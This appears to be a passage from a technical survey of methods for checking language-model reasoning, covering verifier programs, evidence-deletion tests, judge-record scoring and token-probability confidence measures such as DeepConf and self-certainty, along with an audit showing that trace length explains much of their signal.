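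The table gives accuracy when one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, both writes and checks the traces. CLUTRR questions are about how people in a story are related. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers its own checking questions.

| Benchmark | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
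| CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 30, while the planning gain is much larger and comes from 300 trials. With Llama-3.3-70B as the writer, AIME accuracy rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, but the checker was still the much stronger Qwen model, and its feedback may have included parts of the solutions. Zhong and colleagues also did not compare against majority voting, an obvious alternative use of the extra computation.

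The program's share of the checks depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the computation checks on AIME and 62% to 71% on planning, but only 2.8% on CLUTRR, where a statement like "Anna is Ben's aunt" needs no calculation. Replacing all the program's checks with a language model's judgment lowered AIME accuracy to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. It also lowered accuracy by 7 points on medium planning tasks, 5 on large ones and 1.5 on CLUTRR, but made no real difference on small planning tasks.

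Zhong and colleagues tested the checker separately on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, because accuracy after repair doesn't show how well it judges traces. The checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed traces and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, which is good performance, though on easy mathematics.

Program checks can be very fast. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and runs while the model writes, but the checks work only on reasoning whose structure a program can check.

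### Deleting the cited evidence

When a step makes a claim about a document, a checker can test whether the cited passage supports it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each step with a citation and a confidence *c*. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability *p₁* that the full text supports the step. The software then replaces the cited passage with "[REDACTED]", and the verifier estimates the probability *p₀* that the remaining text supports the step. If the step depends on the cited passage, *p₀* should be lower than *p₁*.

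The check measures the change in bits:

required = KL(c, p₀)

observed = KL(p₁, p₀)

KL(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are. The check flags a step if the observed change, measured in KL, is smaller than the required change. Suppose the step "baking takes 4 eggs" has a confidence of 0.9 and cites the sentence about baking. If support is 0.8 with the sentence and 0.1 without it, the observed change is 1.97 bits. A confidence of 0.9 requires 2.54 bits, so the check flags the step. If support with the sentence were 0.95, the observed change would be 2.88 bits and the step would pass.

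Deleting the evidence can change the verdict only when the step looks fairly well supported without it. Whenever *p₀* is below both *p₁* and *c*, the observed figure reaches the required one exactly when *p₁* is at least *c*, whatever the value of *p₀*.

Karim and colleagues tested the check with a fixed confidence target of 0.75. In an artificial task where Mistral-7B had to recall a value across 2,048 tokens of filler, answers were right 99.5% of the time when the trace passed and 63.7% when it didn't. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 83.3% and 61.5%. Only 21.1% of the QuALITY traces passed, so the AUROC of the pass-or-flag decision was about 0.58. Average support with no evidence was about 0.04, so in most cases a step passed if the verifier gave it at least 0.75.

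The method needs token probabilities from the verifier, but not from the model that wrote the trace. It can't show that a passage is true, or that the model used the passage to reach its answer.

### VERDI: scoring the judge's record

When a language model does the checking, someone still has to decide whether to trust its verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, have the judge write its work in a fixed form: list the claims, compare each with the source, label it, and combine the labels into a verdict. A program then computes three scores from this record, without another call to the judge:

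- **Step–verdict alignment:** the share of steps with a conclusion that support the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims on the majority side.
- **Evidence grounding:** the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotes counting more.

A logistic regression combines these with four surface features: length, hedges, negations and number of quotes. It is fitted to verdicts known to be right or wrong.

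Suppose a judge checks three claims about a job applicant, finds support for two and none for the third, and answers "no" because every claim must have support. The verdict is sound, but alignment is 0.33 because only one of the three steps points to "no". (Qi and colleagues give 0.67 for a similar example, which doesn't fit their definition.) The two supported claims lower the score even though they don't conflict with the verdict. Alignment works better when the verdict depends on the balance of evidence than when one unsupported claim settles it.

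With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.717 on SummEval (whether a summary is consistent with its article), 0.737 on FEVER (whether a passage supports a claim) and 0.910 on SciFact (the same task for scientific claims). Record length alone had an AUROC of 0.561 on SummEval and 0.574 on FEVER. These figures measure how well each score predicts whether the *judge* was right about a claim. Qi and colleagues did not test VERDI on mathematical traces or other long chains of inference.

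Much of the signal seems to come from the surface features. Qi and colleagues compared the two groups on four datasets:

| Features used | Company data, GPT-4.1-mini | Company data, GPT-5.4-mini | SummEval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three structural scores | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| Four surface features | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.690 |
| All seven | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

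Surface features did better on three of the four. Wrong verdicts can also have high alignment. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8, often because the judge misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that misreading.

### Omissions and shared mistakes

Trace B of the egg problem, which omits the baking and answers $26, is a hard case for all these methods. Both of its calculations are correct, so VeryTrace's program would accept them, and the language model that judges the conclusion would have to catch the error. VeriCoT might also miss it if its language model supplied the premise that the farmer sells all the eggs left after breakfast. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on reasoning with missing premises, contradictions and made-up facts, and missing premises were the hardest for both to spot.

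A model that checks its own reasoning may also repeat its mistakes. *SymStep* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier self-verification method. Using a solver avoids the problem when checking the inference, but VeriCoT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the traces, translate them and find the premises. If Claude gets a fact about a drug wrong, it can include the error in the trace and then supply the same error as a common-knowledge premise.

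*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a wrong step can seem reasonable until its consequences appear. For example, "Suppose the baking uses no more eggs" is harmless as an assumption, and 13 × 2 = 26 follows from it. The error appears only if the trace then gives $26 as the answer, so even an independent checker may flag the last step or none at all if it checks one step at a time.

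## Confidence computed from next-token probabilities

Most of the methods so far use a finished trace but ignore the next-token probabilities that produced it. Anyone with grey-box access can read at least some of these probabilities with almost no extra computation. Researchers turn them into scores, assuming that a model is less confident when its reasoning leads to a wrong answer than when it leads to a right one.

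### Four measures at one position

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the next-token probabilities at one position in a trace might be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the next token is nearly settled. At another position they might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table applies four measures to both positions, with V as the vocabulary size. The first row assumes that the software drew the most probable token.

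| Measure | Formula | Settled position | Open position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log P(sampled token) | −0.03 | −0.92 |
| Entropy | −Σ P log P | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V × P) | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| Token confidence | −(1/k) Σ log P, over the k most probable tokens | 3.46 | 1.51 |

Entropy is lower when the model is surer, and the other three are higher. Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, and measures how far the distribution is from giving every token the same probability. This formula for token confidence comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, which introduced a method called DeepConf in August 2025. With k = 4, the two values are

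(0.03 + 4.605 + 4.605 + 4.605) / 4 = 3.46

(0.92 + 1.20 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.51

Nearly all of the 3.46 comes from the three tokens that the model will probably not write. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) explain why in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Probabilities add up to 1, so the more probability one token has, the less remains for the others. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, which the minus sign in the formula makes positive.

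However, token confidence can be higher at a position where the model could easily go wrong than at a settled one. In the egg problem, a minus sign after "13" led to the correct trace A and a multiplication sign led to the incorrect trace B. Suppose these two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.298, and two others have 0.001 each. Token confidence is then 3.85, which is higher than at the settled position. Entropy ranks the two positions correctly, at 0.62 here and 0.17 at the settled position. Fu and colleagues use k = 20, so the two likely tokens would supply only two of the 20 terms in the average.

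### Averaging over the whole trace

The simplest way to score a trace is to average a confidence measure over its tokens. Kang and colleagues tested several such averages with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by sampling up to 64 responses per problem and choosing the one with the highest score. On LiveBench-Math, self-certainty was the only measure whose selections kept improving as the number of responses rose to 64. Average log-probability tended to favour responses with no usable answer, many of which repeated themselves. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities.

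Self-certainty was still worse than voting. On the MATH dataset with 64 responses, the response with the highest self-certainty was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for majority voting. Kang and colleagues then combined the two by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank *r* this many votes:

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

With p = 1, three ranked responses get 3, 2 and 1 votes. Setting p = 0 gives plain majority voting, while a very large p selects the top-ranked response. Of the four values compared across all the datasets, p = 1.2 performed best, reaching 64.1%, only 0.7 points above majority voting.

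The score is more useful when there are no matching answers to count, as in writing code. It beat greedy decoding on a code-generation benchmark with both models tested. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) instead applies self-certainty during generation by sampling several candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest value. In several cases, this matched or beat majority voting with a comparable token budget.

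### How DeepConf scores a trace

An average can hide a short stretch of confusion in a long trace. Take ten tokens with confidences of 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Their average is 2.9, the same as for a trace that stays at 2.9 throughout. DeepConf slides a window along the trace and averages within it. With a window of three tokens, the averages are

3.5, 2.83, 2.17, 1.5, 2.17, 2.83, 3.5, 3.5

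Fu and colleagues call each window a group and define three scores:

- **Lowest group confidence** is the smallest window average, here 1.5.
- **Bottom 10% confidence** is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages. With only eight windows, that is the lowest one again.
- **Tail confidence** is the average over a fixed number of tokens at the end. Over the last three tokens it is 3.5, so this score misses the dip in the middle.

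In the experiments, the windows and the tail were usually 2,048 tokens long. The argument for the first two scores is that confidence drops sharply where a model keeps writing "wait" or "think again", and errors often follow. The argument for the tail is that long traces tend to deteriorate towards the end, where the model settles on its answer. The opening of a trace is much less informative. Keeping only the traces in which the model was most confident over the first 10% of tokens lowered accuracy slightly, from an average of 83.0% under majority voting to 81.9%.

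### Filtering votes and stopping traces

DeepConf can use these scores after generation or during it. In the offline version, the model finishes all its traces, and DeepConf keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% by confidence. Each kept trace's answer then counts as a vote, weighted by the trace's confidence.

The online version saves tokens by abandoning weak traces early:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces for the problem, and the software computes the lowest group confidence of each.
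2. The software sets a threshold that the top 10% of these traces would pass (DeepConf-low) or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. The model writes further traces, and the software stops any trace as soon as its current window average falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or when the number of traces reaches a limit.

Lowest group confidence suits this purpose because once a window drops below the threshold, nothing the model writes later can raise the score. Tail confidence, by contrast, isn't known until the trace ends.

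### The 2025 results

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight models on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, with up to 512 traces per problem. The table shows some of the best and worst results. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-8B is a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Model and benchmark | Majority voting | Offline, top 10% by tail confidence | Online, DeepConf-low | Tokens saved online |
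|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 52.7% |

The headline result was 99.9% on AIME 2025. That benchmark has 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is about one problem. Each figure averages 64 runs, but all the runs drew on the same 4,096 traces per problem, so the repetition doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to new problems.

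Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. Weighting the votes without filtering reached only 83.2%, probably because the traces for one problem have fairly similar confidence values. Keeping the top 10% by lowest group confidence helped in 12 of 20 combinations and hurt in the other eight. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model was confidently wrong.

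DeepConf saves tokens by stopping weak traces early and by ending sampling once agreement among the answers reaches 95%. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting over 512 traces used 200 million tokens. DeepConf-high used 194 million without the agreement rule and 88 million with it, while DeepConf-low used 140 million without it and 66 million with it. Almost all of DeepConf-high's saving therefore came from the agreement rule, which ordinary majority voting could also use, though the baseline here always generated all 512 traces.

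### Smaller budgets and smaller models

Keeping only the most confident 10% of traces can lower accuracy when there are fewer traces to choose from. Liu and colleagues sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the filter kept about 13. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy was 81.7% with majority voting, 74.7% after filtering by tail confidence and 73.3% after filtering by bottom 10% confidence. Keeping 90% of the traces made almost no difference to accuracy.

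Liu and colleagues also trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the whole sequence of confidence values. It separated correct from incorrect traces better than DeepConf's scores did, especially when its input included the end of the trace. However, weighting votes by its output raised MMLU accuracy only to 82.4%. They don't report within-problem AUROC, so some of the better separation may come from detecting hard questions. The same concern applies to token confidence generally, since its high pooled AUROC in Zhou and colleagues' test came mostly from comparing answers to different problems.

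*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) used DeepConf and self-certainty as baselines with a half-billion-parameter model. With eight traces per problem on GSM8K, DeepConf reached 33.4% and self-certainty 32.2%, compared with 31.6% for plain voting at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised plain voting to 41.3%, a much larger gain than weighting the votes by confidence gave.

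*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, plots DeepConf's confidence over the course of each trace, with 32 traces for each of three problems. The curves for correct and incorrect traces overlap heavily. Trace length may also explain part of DeepConf's success, as the next section discusses.

### The least probable tenth of the tokens

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence more simply, as the average probability of the least probable 10% of tokens in the trace. If a trace has 20 tokens and the two least probable have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, its confidence is 0.4. Unlike DeepConf, this measure uses the tokens the model actually wrote, and they can come from anywhere in the trace. The idea is that most tokens are routine, so the few uncertain ones carry most of the information.

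The Filtered Reasoning Score measures a model's reasoning across a benchmark, not the reliability of a single answer. The model writes 16 reasoning traces for each problem, and the software pools the traces from all the problems and keeps the most confident 10%. GPT-4o-mini then rates a sample of these from 1 to 5 on internal consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps and factual grounding. The score is the average rating, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

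Pathak and colleagues tested whether a model's most confident traces are also its best reasoned. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trace quality rose from 85.7 among the most confident half to 88.5 among the most confident 10%. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7. However, 79.3% of Phi's most confident 10% had correct answers, slightly more than the DeepSeek model's 77.1%. Many of Phi's confident traces contained a correct answer within otherwise degenerate text. Choosing traces by confidence can therefore help select correct answers while also selecting worse traces.

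GPT-4o-mini had the correct answer when it rated each trace, so its ratings may partly reflect whether the trace's answer was right. But that can't explain Phi's low score, because Phi's answers were slightly more accurate.

### Certain words and uncertain answers

Token probabilities describe the next piece of text, so they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer. Suppose a model answers the egg problem with "$18" half the time, "18 dollars" 40% of the time and "$26" 10% of the time. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) therefore proposes measuring entropy over meanings, using "Paris" and "It's Paris" as an example of two strings with the same meaning. Within a trace, a choice between "so" and "therefore" can also lower confidence without affecting the answer.

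A wrong answer can also have high confidence throughout. In trace B, the error happens when the model writes a multiplication sign after "13". After that, "2 = 26" follows almost automatically, and the model can be nearly certain of every remaining token. One uncertain token barely changes the average of a 2,048-token window. Even a measure based on the least probable tokens would fail if the model had confidently misread the problem from the start.

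Confidence computed from token probabilities can be badly misleading, which is easy to check in code because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied four open-weight coding models in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. On the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. The gap was wider among the least probable 10% of tokens, at 0.730 for failing programs and 0.602 for passing ones. None of the 10% of programs in which CodeLlama was most confident passed.

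CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of these tasks, and the comparison is between programs for different tasks, so the result may reflect the kinds of tasks it failed more than individual attempts. On the easier benchmark MBPP+, keeping only the 10% of its programs with the highest confidence raised the pass rate from 46.0% to 65.8%.

Training can also raise confidence without making it more informative. On MBPP+, the average token probability in failing programs from another model, OpenCoder, was 0.869 before instruction tuning and 0.922 after. The AUROC of its confidence stayed close to chance, at 0.52 before and 0.51 after. A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, or even for a later version of the same model.

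### P(True)

One way around the problem of wording is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model the question and its own proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the "True" option. The software reads this probability directly, so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

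Some versions count only the two permitted replies:

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If the model gives 0.6 to "True", 0.2 to "False" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Without worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues' models were poorly calibrated and usually gave scores near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions, but less on GSM8K and programming problems, where each answer is a long worked solution.

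Later results for P(True) vary widely. In the comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues described earlier, a version of P(True) was the best of four scores for weighting votes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the average log-probability of the chosen answer on multiple-choice questions, without any written reasoning. P(True) raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, but lowered it from 0.614 to 0.494 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Results also depended on the prompt's wording, with a smaller Qwen model scoring 0.548 on TruthfulQA with one version and 0.620 with another.

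On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. For one of them, a Gemini model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.507 for P(True). P(True) avoids the problem of wording, but the same model produces and judges the answer, so a misconception behind a wrong answer can also raise the probability of "True".

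## How much token confidence owes to trace length

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong. Any score that changes with length will therefore predict correctness to some extent, even if it captures nothing else about the reasoning. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that length accounts for all of the measurable predictive power of DeepConf's lowest group confidence, at least on one small model.

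### Short traces and right answers

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 traces per question from four open-weight models and compared the accuracy of each question's shortest trace, a random one and the longest, leaving out traces that hit the token limit. The table averages the results over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

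| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

For all four models, choosing the longest trace reduced accuracy compared with a random choice by more than choosing the shortest improved it. Length is therefore more useful for ruling out bad traces than for finding the best one. On GPQA Diamond, the shortest trace beat a random one by only 1 to 4 points for three of the models and was slightly worse for the largest. In nearly every mathematics comparison, a vote among the first three traces to finish was more accurate than a vote among all the traces, of which there were up to ten per question.

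Part of the extra length comes from dead ends, which the failed-step fraction counts. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, looked for other causes. One possibility was GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length and so penalizes long wrong answers less. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant that drops the division, length still predicted correctness about as well (AUROC 0.591, compared with 0.585 for ordinary GRPO). They considered "forking tokens" a more likely cause. These are tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where many continuations are plausible. In two reasoning models, the median correlation between the number of these tokens and trace length was above 0.8.

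Methods that count hedges may owe much of their performance to trace length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that hedge counts had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which fell to 0.474, about chance, after removing the part that length explains.

Althoubi also tested how well length alone predicts correctness across eight models. Its AUROC was 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The highest value on MATH-500 (0.929) came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, although Devic and colleagues had concluded that length becomes informative through such training. Althoubi attributes the gap between mathematics and multiple choice to mathematics problems varying more in how much writing they need, so that length tracks their difficulty. If so, length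 would help predict which problems a model gets wrong, but not help choose among its answers to the same problem.

### Auditing DeepConf

Mallappa's audit compares answers to the same problem, using 16 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had found that this model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged 5,541 tokens longer than its right answers to the same problems.

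The audit ranks traces by lowest group confidence (the smallest average over any 2,048 consecutive tokens) and then, as a baseline, from shortest to longest. It excludes traces that hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer from the AUROC, since they would make length look like a better predictor than it is.

To measure what confidence adds beyond length, Mallappa subtracts each problem's average from the confidence scores and from the logarithms of the trace lengths. Mallappa then fits a single line across all problems to predict score from length, and computes the AUROC from the part of each score that the line doesn't predict. Suppose three traces for one problem have 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and score 3.2, 2.9 and 2.9. Relative to their average of 3.0, the scores are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If scores typically fall by 0.1 each time length doubles, the line predicts +0.1, 0 and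 −0.1, and subtracting these predictions leaves +0.1, −0.1 and 0. The longest trace now ranks above the middle one because it has the same score despite being longer.

| Score | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |

All figures are within-problem AUROCs. Counting tokens clearly beats DeepConf's score on MATH500 and matches it on GSM8K. With length removed, DeepConf's score is at chance on both.

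Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so a confidence score is worth computing only if it adds something to the count. This is the reason to remove the effect of length, even though length may carry some of the same evidence as confidence, since a model that is stuck may both write more and have lower confidence.

### Why the minimum falls in a longer trace

The lowest value in a series can only stay the same or fall as the series grows. How far it falls depends on whether the values drift slowly or jump about. Take nine token confidences and a window of three tokens:

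- **Slow drift:** 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2. The window averages are 3, 3.33, 3.67, 4, 3.33, 2.67 and 2.
- **Same values, mixed up:** 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2. Every window average is 3.

After three or six tokens, the lowest average is 3 in both series. After nine, it is 2 in the first and still 3 in the second. Averaging smooths out fast changes but not slow ones.

The fall doesn't require the model to become less confident over time. Suppose that each stretch of three tokens sits at 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, whatever came before. The lowest window average then equals the lowest stretch, and its expected value is

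- 3 for one stretch,
- 2 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2.56 for two, and
- 2 + 8/27 + 1/27 = 2.33 for three.

The fractions are the chances that every stretch is at least 3 and that every stretch is 4. A longer trace gets a lower score by chance alone.

Real token confidence behaves more like the first series. Mallappa measured its spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variance comes from slow and fast fluctuations, and found that most came from slow drifts. If neighbouring values were independent, averaging 2,048 of them would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √2048, about 45, and the lowest average would hardly change with trace length.

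Two controls test this explanation within individual traces of at least 6,144 tokens. As the audited part of a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest group confidence fell by an average of 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. The first control shuffles the tokens' confidence values, which keeps the values but removes the slow drift, and this reduced the fall to 0.15.

The second control splits the series into slow and fast waves and shifts each wave by a random amount. This moves the dips to arbitrary places but leaves the slow waves as strong as before. The fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, larger than in the real traces. Slow drift can therefore produce the whole effect without any loss of confidence at particular points in the reasoning.

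Among correct MATH500 traces, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for lowest group confidence and −0.08 for mean confidence, so most of the dependence on length there comes from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so their lowest group confidence was the same as their mean confidence. Mean confidence fell with length on GSM8K (−0.50), which taking a minimum can't explain.

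### Fast fluctuations

The spectrum also contains a small signal that length doesn't fully explain. Wrong traces had relatively more fluctuation over periods of two to three tokens, while correct ones had relatively more over periods of about 18 tokens. Since 18 tokens is about the length of a short sentence or an equation, Mallappa suggested that correct traces may have a steadier step-by-step rhythm, but did not test this.

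After the effect of trace length was removed, a score based only on the fastest fluctuations in token confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. A trained combination of eight frequency bands had an AUROC of 0.509 on MATH500 and 0.601 on GSM8K. That GSM8K result (95% interval 0.543 to 0.657) is the clearest sign of information beyond length. But adding the fast-fluctuation score to length did not improve on length alone for either benchmark.

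On MATH500, token confidence dropped to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average at words like "wait" and recovered over roughly 50 tokens. The dip looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces had slightly more of these words (6.7 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.8 in right ones).

### Stopping early or sampling less

DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping weak traces. Mallappa simulated this by letting four traces per problem finish and using their confidence as a baseline for the other 12. One rule stopped a trace when the moving average of its confidence fell below a threshold. Another, called CUSUM, added up the shortfall from the baseline and stopped the trace when the total grew too large, so a long, mild drop could trigger it as well as a short, deep one.

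Neither stopping rule beat sampling fewer traces. On MATH500, with half the compute of 16 full traces, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, accuracy was 90.8% for fewer traces, 89.4% for CUSUM and 88.7% for DeepConf's 2,048-token window. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 40% to 70% of the compute. The audit used 200 and 300 problems, which is too few to resolve gaps of less than about a point.

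Filtering traces before the vote didn't reliably improve accuracy either, though MATH500 left almost no room for improvement. Majority voting was right on 92.0% of those problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so a perfect selector would have gained only one problem. GSM8K is a fairer test because voting reached 91.0% against a ceiling of 98.0%. Filtering there gave accuracies between 87.7% and 93.3%, and no score consistently beat the full vote.

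### Do larger models behave the same way?

The audit covers one small model on fairly easy problems, whereas DeepConf's best results came from much larger models on harder ones. Only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the 0.486 has a 95% interval of 0.372 to 0.607, and a modest real signal is still possible. GSM8K had 96 such problems and a narrower interval (0.463 to 0.575), but most of its traces were too short for DeepConf's window to matter.

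In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for DeepConf from three larger models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters. They sorted the responses to each benchmark into ten groups of similar length and computed AUROC within each group. Averaged over four benchmarks, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected when responses in a group differ little in length. The AUROC of mean token confidence, DeepConf's measure, fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. Self-certainty was less stable, with its AUROC falling from 0.678 to 0.561 for Gemma 4 but only from 0.722 to 0.691 for Qwen3.5.

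This result doesn't contradict the audit, because Braun and colleagues tested the mean instead of the minimum, and their groups contain answers to different problems. Traces of equal length can come from problems of different difficulty, so the remaining 0.660 may partly reflect difficulty.

Another of their experiments shows that mean confidence also depends on length. They gave Gemma 4 short factual questions, filled its reasoning with a count from 1 to as high as 20,000, and kept the answer the same. As the count grew, mean confidence moved towards the level typical of counting, which is high because the text is very predictable. Padding can therefore raise a trace's mean confidence, while the minimum tends to fall with length.

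Althoubi's results for voting are closer to the audit's. The study compared seven ways of weighting votes with plain majority voting over eight traces, using eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, and weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The study did not include DeepConf's windowed scores or filtering, so it did not test DeepConf's strongest reported setting.

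### Uncertainty profiles

A minimum or an average reduces thousands of values to one. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, keep more of the sequence by describing its shape. They compute three kinds of uncertainty at each position:

- **Distributional:** the entropy of the next-token distribution.
- **Committal:** *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model wrote. It is largest at *p* = 0.5.
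- **Epistemic:** how strongly *p* would respond to small changes in the model's weights, measured as the squared length of its gradient. This is meant to show how well the training data support the token.

The method measures each of three signals for the next token and again for the model's eventual answer, which gives six series per trace. Five features describe each series: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter, the slope of a fitted line, and how well that line fits. A classifier uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is right. Computing the gradients requires white-box access, but entropy alone did nearly as well for some models.

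The table shows AUROC for a logistic regression on the profile and for self-certainty. ProntoQA consists of small logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
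| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile's advantage is largest for Llama 3.1 and much smaller for the two reasoning models at the bottom. Unlike self-certainty, the profile also learns from labelled answers.

In most cases, uncertainty was higher throughout wrong traces than correct ones and declined less. (The paper's discussion links a steeper decline to wrong answers, but its abstract and detailed results link it to correct ones.) The difference in linearity was less consistent. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in wrong traces for the reasoning models.

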